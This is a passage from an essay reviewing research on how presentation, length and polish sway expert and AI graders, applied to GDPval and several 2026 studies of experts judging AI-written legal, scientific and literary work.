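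Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the abstract with the equation than the one without.

| Field of postgraduate degree | Participants | Average advantage for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

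The advantage was statistically significant only in the last two rows. The humanities and social sciences were the fields closest to the subject of the abstracts, yet people with degrees in them were impressed by an equation that people from technical fields ignored. The useful knowledge in this experiment seems to have been knowledge of equations, since someone who can read the equation can see that it has nothing to do with food sharing among fishing families.

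Experience of reading research didn't protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. A careful referee would object to a meaningless equation in an abstract, but the mathematicians and scientists didn't penalise it. Their difference of −1.3 points is well within chance.

Eriksson didn't test his participants' mathematical ability, so people from different fields may have differed in some other relevant way. They were also online workers paid 50 cents for about five minutes, and most had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, so they were more educated readers than practising experts.

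A finance manager reading a report on scanners can judge a lease calculation, but a paragraph on "Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis" may impress her if she has never run one.

### Two ways of being persuaded

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), is the main theory of when such details matter. People who are able and motivated to think about the arguments in a message, which the model calls elaboration, form their opinion largely from the strength of those arguments. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. People who lack either the ability or the motivation rely more on peripheral cues, such as the speaker's reputation or the number of arguments. Most judgments fall somewhere between these two extremes.

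Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman (1981) told college students about a proposal to make students pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some heard strong arguments for it and others weak ones. The researchers attributed the proposal to either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. Students who thought the exam might start the following year, and so affect them, responded mainly to the arguments, while those who thought it would start in ten years responded mainly to the source.

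On this theory, expertise makes a judge better able to examine content, and a professional assignment makes the judge more motivated to do so. Presentation should therefore influence experts less, as it did in the neuroscience experiments. The theory still allows for some effect, because a visible feature can influence careful readers in other ways.

A careful reader may treat polish as evidence of care. Expertise could make this worse, since professionals have seen enough documents to learn the connection between the two.

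The feature can also change how someone reads the arguments. In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (1994), Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran gave people a description of a new telephone answering machine, attributed to either a respected consumer magazine or a discount store. When the description was clearly strong or clearly weak, people who thought their opinion mattered went by its content. When the evidence was mixed, such readers interpreted it more favourably if it was attributed to the magazine. The auditors who excused odd figures at a client whose strategy they admired did something similar.

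The author's apparent ability can work in the same way. In an experiment in *The Message or the Messenger*, mock jurors thought a witness had more general expertise when the testimony gave a more satisfying explanation. The effect was about 0.36 SD, twice that of giving the witness a PhD instead of a bachelor's degree. The jurors were lay people, but their inference was reasonable, and a professional could easily make it too. It goes wrong when the explanation is satisfying for an irrelevant reason.

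The theory therefore suggests that presentation should sway experts most when the content is hard to judge and the cue seems informative. Whether an expert is in that position depends on several conditions that can vary separately.

### Knowledge of the exact subject

Expertise seems to protect a judge only narrowly. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) describes a study of 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. Irrelevant detail still influenced scientists when they judged explanations from outside their own field. By contrast, Diekmann and colleagues (2015) found that adding neuroscience to the description of a personality test did not sway specialists in personnel selection, who assess such tests at work.

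Skill can also depend on a familiar context. Etan Green, Justin Rao and David Rothschild gave professionals a task with the same logic as one they were good at, but without the usual context, and their performance fell sharply, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Department of duh* (2019). The researchers concluded that the expertise was "more heuristic than conceptual", meaning that the professionals had learned which signs to follow more than why the signs worked.

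If that is common, it creates a problem for grading. An experienced lawyer may judge contracts partly by features that good contracts in her office share, such as defined terms, numbered clauses and a familiar order. Those features are a good guide as long as the people who produce them also get the law right. A contract that has them but gets the law wrong would mislead her more than it would mislead a novice, who doesn't know what a good contract looks like. This is an inference from one abstract about a different task, and the neuroscience experiments didn't test it.

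GDPval matches its graders to tasks by occupation, which is a much closer fit than asking historians to judge a website on bullying. Still, an occupation covers many subjects. An accountant who has spent ten years on payroll knows the vocabulary of a lease comparison but may not know what a scanner's maintenance should cost in year seven, and so could accept a confident paragraph about it.

### Reading time

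Time is part of what the model calls ability. Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock (1976) had students listen to a message about tuition fees while they watched for flashes on a screen. As the flashes became more frequent, strong arguments persuaded the students less and weak arguments persuaded them more. Distracted students had less attention left to find flaws in the weak arguments, and a rushed grader is probably in a similar position.

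None of the experiments on experts varied how long they had to read, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Extra time helps only if the judge uses it on the substance. A bad explanation of the curse of knowledge takes ten seconds to read, and an hour wouldn't help someone who hadn't thought to ask whether it explains anything. Padding also leaves less time for each page. A grader with 50 minutes has more than eight minutes a page for a 6-page report, but less than three for an 18-page one.

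### Something to check against

The psychiatric abstracts that contained both plain results and an overstated conclusion barely misled Japanese doctors, who could compare the two. GDPval's reference files should help graders in the same way, if they think to check them.

The neuroscience experiments show why that condition matters. Participants saw the description of the finding on the same screen as the explanation, so they only had to compare the two to see that a bad explanation was circular. Many still rated it highly because they didn't recognise what needed checking. An expert's main advantage may be knowing where documents of a certain kind usually go wrong. An experienced lease accountant, for example, looks for the end date of the maintenance contract before reading the summary.

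### Accountability

Expecting to explain a judgment usually motivates people to think harder about it. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Philip Tetlock gave people evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict put too much weight on what they read first, while those told beforehand that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people after they had read the evidence didn't help, presumably because their first impression had already shaped how they interpreted the case.

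The timing of a request for reasons matters when a grader sees a well-designed first page before the cost tables. GDPval's graders know in advance that they must write a justification, so they should benefit more than someone whose manager asks for reasons afterwards.

In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they do know, they tend to shift towards that view. A junior consultant who has to defend her choice to a partner who likes glossy decks may become more biased towards them. For accountability to help, the audience also has to care how she reached her verdict, not just what it was.

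The evidence from professionals is thinner. Wang's small experiment with auditors didn't find that accountability reduced the influence of a favourable overall view. Accountability makes people look harder, but that can't help with something they don't know how to assess.

### Judging side by side

Christopher Hsee's research explains why a comparison can reverse a preference. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), he asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover.

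| How people saw the dictionaries | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, one each | $24 | $20 |
| Together | $19 | $27 |

Hsee calls judging one option alone separate evaluation, and judging options side by side joint evaluation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, so people who saw only one dictionary relied on the condition of its cover. People who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, and decided that this mattered more than its torn cover. In Hsee's terms, the number of entries is hard to evaluate alone but easy to evaluate by comparison.

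The dictionary example is encouraging for grading because the cover is presentation and the entries are substance. If only one of the scanner reports includes maintenance after year five, the manager may not notice that those costs are missing when reading the other report alone. With both reports, the manager can easily see the extra rows in one table. Comparison should weaken the effect of presentation whenever it exposes a difference in substance.

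Comparison can also increase the weight a judge gives to design. A spelling mistake in a heading is just as obvious when a report is read alone, but it is hard to tell whether the report's spacing and colours are a little better than average without another report beside it. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later called a related problem distinction bias. People who compare options side by side can overestimate how much a small difference will matter to them once they have only one.

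Experiments on irrelevant neuroscience suggest that comparison doesn't reliably protect lay judges. After excluding eight outliers, the meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a larger effect in within-subjects designs (0.28 SD) than in between-subjects ones (0.18 SD). In one experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues (2013), a brain image raised ratings by about 0.5 SD when people had already seen a version without it, but not when they saw the image first. Comparing the two versions seems to have led people to prefer the one with the image.

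Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, ran the experiment closest to pairwise grading. Students and online workers read about a psychological finding, saw a good and a bad explanation of it side by side, and either chose the more satisfying one or called the two equal.

| Which explanations contained neuroscience | Trials on which people chose the good explanation |
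|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

The good explanation was still the most popular choice when only the bad one mentioned the brain, so people hadn't ignored the substance. But the irrelevant detail lowered its share of choices by about 12 percentage points, compared with when neither explanation mentioned neuroscience. Most of the effect came from the students. Weisberg and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices. When neuroscience was included, 58% of these responses mentioned it, and 84% of those counted it in an explanation's favour. One participant thought brain scans seemed "more accurate". These people openly cited the neuroscience because they thought it was a good reason for their choice.

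The researchers didn't test pairs in which only the good explanation had neuroscience, which would have shown whether neuroscience also helps a good explanation. In their other experiments, the plain phrase "brain scans" worked as well as technical terms such as "fMRI". Useless extra words also raised ratings, independently of neuroscience and by about as much.

All of these judges were lay people, and the explanations were a sentence or two long. Experts can make better use of a comparison because they know which differences matter. A neuroscientist who sees that only one explanation mentions the frontal lobe can dismiss the mention as irrelevant, and may mark that explanation down. The direct test would have experts grade the same pairs of reports, some separately and some together, and measure how much a change in layout changes their grades in each case.

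### Reviewers who expect polish

Some professionals read documents that they know someone wrote to persuade them. In an audit, staff record their tests and conclusions in workpapers, which a more senior auditor reviews before the firm signs off. The preparer wants the file to pass without awkward questions, so Jay Rich, Ira Solomon and Ken Trotman (1997) described audit review as persuasion, with the preparer trying to convince the reviewer and the reviewer trying to see through the attempt. Hun-Tong Tan and Trotman (2003) studied the reviewer's side in *Reviewers' Responses to Anticipated Stylization Attempts by Preparers of Audit Workpapers*, where "stylization" means shaping the file to suit its reviewer.

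Most reviewers were once preparers, so they know how files are written, which is a different kind of knowledge from accounting. A reviewer who expects every file to have a confident tone has good reason to give that tone little weight.

However, discounting is easy to get wrong. The reviewer has to guess how much of the polish is salesmanship, since a preparer with excellent evidence will also write a clear, confident memo. Marking every confident memo down by the same amount penalizes honest preparers for other preparers' salesmanship. The students who distrusted statements because they were printed legibly made a similar error.

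Reviewers can also discount what is on the page more easily than they can allow for what is missing. They may see through a preparer's strong wording, but if the preparer leaves out a test that went badly, they have to suspect the omission before they can ask about it.

Audit reviewers can send a file back with questions, and they see work by the same people year after year, so they can learn whose confidence to trust. A grader who receives two unlabelled reports can't question either author and will probably never learn which one was right. The grader has only two of the reviewer's protections, a general suspicion of polish and the reference files.

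## Expert judgments of AI-written work

Most of the experts described so far judged human work, and most of the people who judged AI text were members of the public. In GDPval and several studies from 2026, skilled people judged work that language models had written. None of these studies changed a document's presentation while keeping its content exactly the same, so they can't measure bias directly. But they give some idea of what professionals object to in AI work and how much its length and format affect their verdicts.

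### Why GDPval's experts rejected AI work

Patwardhan and colleagues used the experts' written justifications to classify the main reason each model lost to the human professional. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't supply it, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 made the fewest mistakes of this kind and lost mainly because of formatting.

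Claude Opus 4.1, the best model overall in the original results, did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, and it led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slide decks. GPT-5 was better at calculations and at following instructions carefully, and it led on plain-text work.

This is only weak evidence against a strong halo effect. If Claude's handsome slides had made graders overrate its figures, they should have rejected few of its files for inaccuracy, yet they rejected even fewer of GPT-5's. But the researchers assigned each loss only one reason. A grader who finds text running off the slides of a GPT-5 deck will probably give that as the reason, so a wrong total in the same deck isn't counted. The analysis also covers only losses, so it misses any case in which Claude won because its good looks hid a mistake.

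Formatting is also part of many GDPval tasks. On a conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues describe a task in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii writes instructions for managing reservations. The client wants a PDF that is "easy to follow, professionally branded, and suitable for both print and digital use". A grader who rejects a messy PDF for this task is judging whether it does what the client asked.

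Many of GPT-5's losses were narrow. Other experts who reviewed them rated GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the human's roughly half the time, and bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. Presentation is most likely to decide a comparison when both files are usable.

### Fixing GPT-5's formatting

Many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors, so the team wrote a general prompt to prevent them. They instructed GPT-5 to turn every page or slide into an image and look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. They also told it to avoid unusual characters and unnecessary words, and to check its files against the request before submitting them.

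| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PDFs with stray black squares | Over half | None |
| PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |
| Agents that inspected their files visually | 15% | 97% |

GPT-5's win rate against human professionals rose by 5 percentage points. If it started at the 39% reported elsewhere in the paper, the gain is about 0.18 SD by the simplest conversion.

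The five points GPT-5 gained from experts when its files were repaired may not reflect cosmetic changes alone, because some of the errors affected the content. If a black square replaces the dash in "£40,000–60,000", a reader may not know whether the figure is a range. Text that runs off a slide can't be read at all. Experts may have preferred the repaired files because they could read more of them.

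The prompt also covered more than appearance. It instructed GPT-5 to check its work for correctness, and matching each instruction to part of the file could expose a missing section. At the same time, the team let GPT-5 fetch material from the web and had it produce four versions of each answer, from which another copy of GPT-5 chose the best. Either change could have improved the substance.

To isolate bias, a researcher could take GPT-5's original files, fix only the formatting flaws that don't hide content, and ask experts which version has the more reliable figures. Both versions would have the same figures, so any preference for the corrected one would be a mistake.

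Almost two thirds of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors after the fix, so these results mostly concern visibly broken decks and provide little evidence on whether a beautiful deck beats a tidy one. Models have also improved. In the poster for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, the top model won or tied about 74% of comparisons. Better substance and better-looking files could both have contributed.

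### Lawyers and longer answers

Length is easier to study because researchers can change it deliberately. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons of AI-written legal work from practising lawyers. The 51 lawyers in the project had a median of ten years' experience, and the 30 tasks included drafting a client email and analysing a court order. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write all the answers, instructing it to work at three levels (intermediate, good and excellent) that differed in qualities such as depth, precision and completeness.

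The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, so the lawyers could have been responding to quality, length or both.

To find out, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed which answer was longer. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the intermediate one to be as much longer than the excellent answer as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer would have about 3,000.

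| Comparison | Pairs | Preferred the excellent answer when it was longer | Preferred it when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of this result is due to length. The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer by L percentage points, being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and its other merits add Q points in both cases. Then 50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7, which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length would therefore account for about two thirds of the excellent answer's original advantage, and the answer would win about 57% of comparisons between answers of equal length. The estimate is rough, and the share of the advantage due to other merits could plausibly be anywhere from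 6% to 57%.

The length component is about 0.5 standard deviations, close to the effect of padding peer reviews. But the padding was designed to add nothing, while the longer legal answers may have contained more useful analysis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Completeness was one of the qualities that separated an excellent answer from an intermediate one, so tripling the length of an intermediate answer may have improved it. A lawyer who prefers a memo that covers more contingencies isn't necessarily making a mistake.

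The experiment suggests that comparing documents side by side isn't enough to remove the advantage of length. These lawyers knew the subject and saw both answers, but slightly more than half the time they chose the longer one, which Claude had written to a lower standard.

The lawyers also worked quickly, taking a median of just under two minutes per comparison. Each judged three answers in three pairs, so a typical task took about six minutes, and many were probably skimming. GDPval's graders have far more time to notice that a long document repeats itself.

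The lawyers also scored answers to other tasks from the set against checklists that legal experts had written. The higher-level answer scored higher in only 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half, and about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Because the higher-level answer was nearly always the longer one, the checklists must have given length very little advantage. They also gave very little advantage to the quality Claude was supposed to be adding, perhaps because many of the criteria didn't measure it. Using a checklist can therefore reduce the reward for length without making the verdict more accurate.

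### Trained writers and lay readers

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers as experts, nearly all of them students or graduates of master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three language models each wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The same 28 writers and 131 lay people recruited online then judged these passages in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

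When the models worked from instructions and examples in a prompt, the experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. The lay judges preferred AI writing in both cases.

When explaining their judgments, lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a passage for being easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. This fits the idea that people without expertise rely more on ease of reading, although people's stated reasons are an unreliable guide to what influenced them.

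Judgments of fiction can't show whether experts mistake style for accuracy, because style is much of what they are supposed to judge and a short story has no incorrect figures that smooth prose could hide. The expert judges had also written the competing human passages, so they may have favoured work by people with similar training and tastes.

The reversal after further training matters more for professional grading. The experts recognised weaknesses in the first set of AI passages, but their opinion of the models' writing rose when the models improved. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said they had lost confidence in their ability to tell good human writing from AI writing. An experienced lawyer who has learned to spot the faults in this year's AI memos may likewise find that next year's memos don't have them.

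### Physicists and AI reviewers

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, did more to remove differences in presentation. For each of eight research projects, a researcher and three AI models from 2025 separately wrote one-page proposals from the same background and goal. All the proposals had the same sections and visual format, and the team used ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar in the human ones. Four physicists and two newer AI models then scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on four criteria, without labels showing who had written it.

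| Reviewers | Average score, 8 human proposals | Average score, 24 AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The physicists' scores suggest that the AI proposals were about as good as the human ones, at least on a single page. But with only eight human proposals, the experiment could have missed a true difference of nearly half a point in either direction. The reviewers also co-wrote the paper and were not always specialists in the topic. Because the formats matched, the experiment tests the content and the remaining differences in prose, and can't show how the physicists would have responded to a better layout.

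The AI reviewers agreed closely with the physicists about the human proposals but scored the AI proposals almost a point higher. Liu and colleagues call this a systematic preference for AI writing. One possible cause is the scoring criteria, under which proposals earned top marks for specifying their tools precisely and addressing risks and contingencies. When explaining why they thought a proposal was AI-written, the AI reviewers mentioned exhaustive lists of tools and boilerplate steps for managing risk. They may have rewarded proposals simply for including these passages, much as experts gave padded reviews higher marks for coverage. The physicists sometimes noticed that the listed tools were irrelevant.

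Companies often replace expert graders with AI ones in benchmarks to save money. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another. But the grader agreed with the experts less often when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. Expert and AI graders can therefore be biased in different ways, even when they usually agree.

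### Rankings by AI judges

Remeli and Hardt (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Correct Looks Better*, but their judges were language models, not people. They had models answer questions with checkable answers from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Other models then compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct one. The researchers ranked the answering models by these preferences and compared the ranking with how many questions each model had got right.

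The rankings were very similar, with only 6% to 9% of pairs of models in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks. Adjusting for length, headings, bold text and lists barely changed the rankings, even though both answers were right or both wrong in almost 60% of comparisons.

Style still affected individual verdicts. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the question and answer three times at the end of one response. When both responses were right or both were wrong, this cut the AI judge's chance of choosing the first response from 65% to 29%. When only one was right, the repetition had no clear effect. The judge seems to have used presentation mainly when the responses were equally correct. Human experts may or may not do the same, and the question of whether to lease or buy scanners rarely has an answer as clear-cut as that of a sum.

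A ranking of models can also be reliable even when a bias helps every model. Suppose three models deserve to beat professionals in 30%, 40% and 46% of comparisons, and polish adds six points to each. The models stay in the same order, but the best one now wins 52% of the time and appears to beat the professionals. GDPval's main claims concern the comparison with professionals, so an accurate ranking of models is not enough to support them. Remeli and Hardt themselves say that style can distort absolute measurements more than rankings.

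### What polish signals now

Polish becomes a less reliable sign of quality when software makes everyone's reports look clean. Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar pattern for complex writing in scientific preprints. GDPval offers another example, though its evidence comes from the reasons graders gave. Claude's files looked best, but GPT-5's strength was accuracy, so someone choosing between the two by appearance would have had little reason to expect the more accurate file.

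Polish can become misleading as well as useless as a sign of accuracy. Suppose that half the reports reaching the manager come from AI and half from people. AI reports look polished 95% of the time and are accurate 70% of the time, while human reports look polished 60% of the time and are accurate 80% of the time. Within each group, polish is unrelated to accuracy. Overall, though, 74% of the polished reports are accurate, compared with 79% of the rest, because a polished report is more likely than an unpolished one to have come from AI.

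These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on which source is more accurate. If AI reports were accurate more often than human ones, polished reports would again be more likely to be accurate, because polish would still be a sign of AI authorship. A professional can't know which source is more accurate without checking many reports of the same type, and the answer may change with each new model.

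Some reviewers already treat polish as a sign of AI. The physicists described proposals they suspected of being AI-written as "too clean" or "very tight", and took named papers, insider jargon and the word "we" as signs of a human author. They correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones, but individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a feature suggested an AI or a human author. These signs may also become unreliable, since a model can write "we" or cite a paper too.

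### Believing that AI wrote it

If graders recognise polished text as AI-written, they may hold it against the author. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested whether an authorship label alone changes people's preferences. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. Participants saw a human and an AI version and chose the one that better matched the intended style. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. They also gave 13 AI models the same task.

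| Labels | 556 people chose the AI text | 13 AI models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that the AI text appeared to be human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 points. They shifted the AI judges' choices by 34.3 points, even though the AI reviewers of the physics proposals had favoured unlabelled AI writing.

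The effect on people may partly reflect Queneau's reputation, since his name appeared on the human label and GPT-4's on the AI label. The researchers repeated the test with plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and got similar results, but only with AI judges. Literary style is also a matter of taste, so a label can influence a judgment of style more easily than a judgment of a cost calculation.

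GDPval's graders saw no labels, but Patwardhan and colleagues concede that they may have recognised the models' styles. The Queneau experiment allows a rough estimate of how much that could matter. Without labels, people in that experiment chose the AI text 55.3% of the time. That share fell by 7.5 points when they knew the text was AI and rose by 6.2 points when they thought it was human. If GDPval's graders guessed correctly three times in four, as the physicists roughly did, and reacted to a guess as strongly as to a label, the AI win rate would fall by about 4 points. That is nearly as much as GPT-5 gained from its new prompt and the other changes.

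The true penalty could easily be smaller. Readers who guess that AI wrote something are less certain than readers who see a label, and the physicists scored AI proposals no lower than human ones despite usually knowing which was which. But a dislike of AI writing and a liking for polish could both affect the same judgment and partly cancel out, and a benchmark's overall win rate wouldn't show this.

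### Warning graders about bias

Some researchers now warn their graders about biases. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long AI-written research reports, to help build a system that writes scoring criteria. The guidelines for the graders list several biases to look out for.

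- **Length:** padding, repetition and material outside the question should count against a report.
- **Formatting:** headings, bold text and bullet points matter only if they make the report more coherent or help it answer the question.
- **Citations:** annotators should check whether the sources are relevant and support the claims, instead of counting them.
- **First impressions:** annotators must read both reports in full before comparing them on each criterion and choosing.

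When the criteria conflict, annotators are to put answering the question first and coherence last, because a fluent report that misses the question is of limited use. The researchers also hide the models' names and randomise which report appears on the left. Unlike the warnings, these two measures don't depend on annotators noticing their own bias.

Warnings alone may not do much, since instructions didn't protect Thorndike's officers from the halo effect. The first-impression rule may work better because it changes what annotators do, not just what they try to keep in mind. But it takes time, and Lv and colleagues suggest 10 to 15 minutes per pair. At about 250 words a minute, an annotator can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes, which is enough to read two reports of about 940 words twice each, as the guidelines require. Research reports of this kind are often several thousand words long, so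 many annotators would have to skim.

Before starting, annotators had to agree with at least 80% of the researchers' verdicts on 20 practice pairs, and the researchers kept testing them on similar pairs afterwards. These checks can't show whether the warnings work, because if the researchers slightly preferred long reports, annotators who shared that preference would pass.

No study described here compared graders who received such warnings with graders who didn't. A researcher could give both groups the same two sets of paired reports. In one set, the longer report's extra pages would be padding, and in the other, they would contain analysis the client needed. Because people can overcorrect, a useful warning would make graders less likely to choose the padded report without making them less likely to choose the thorough one.
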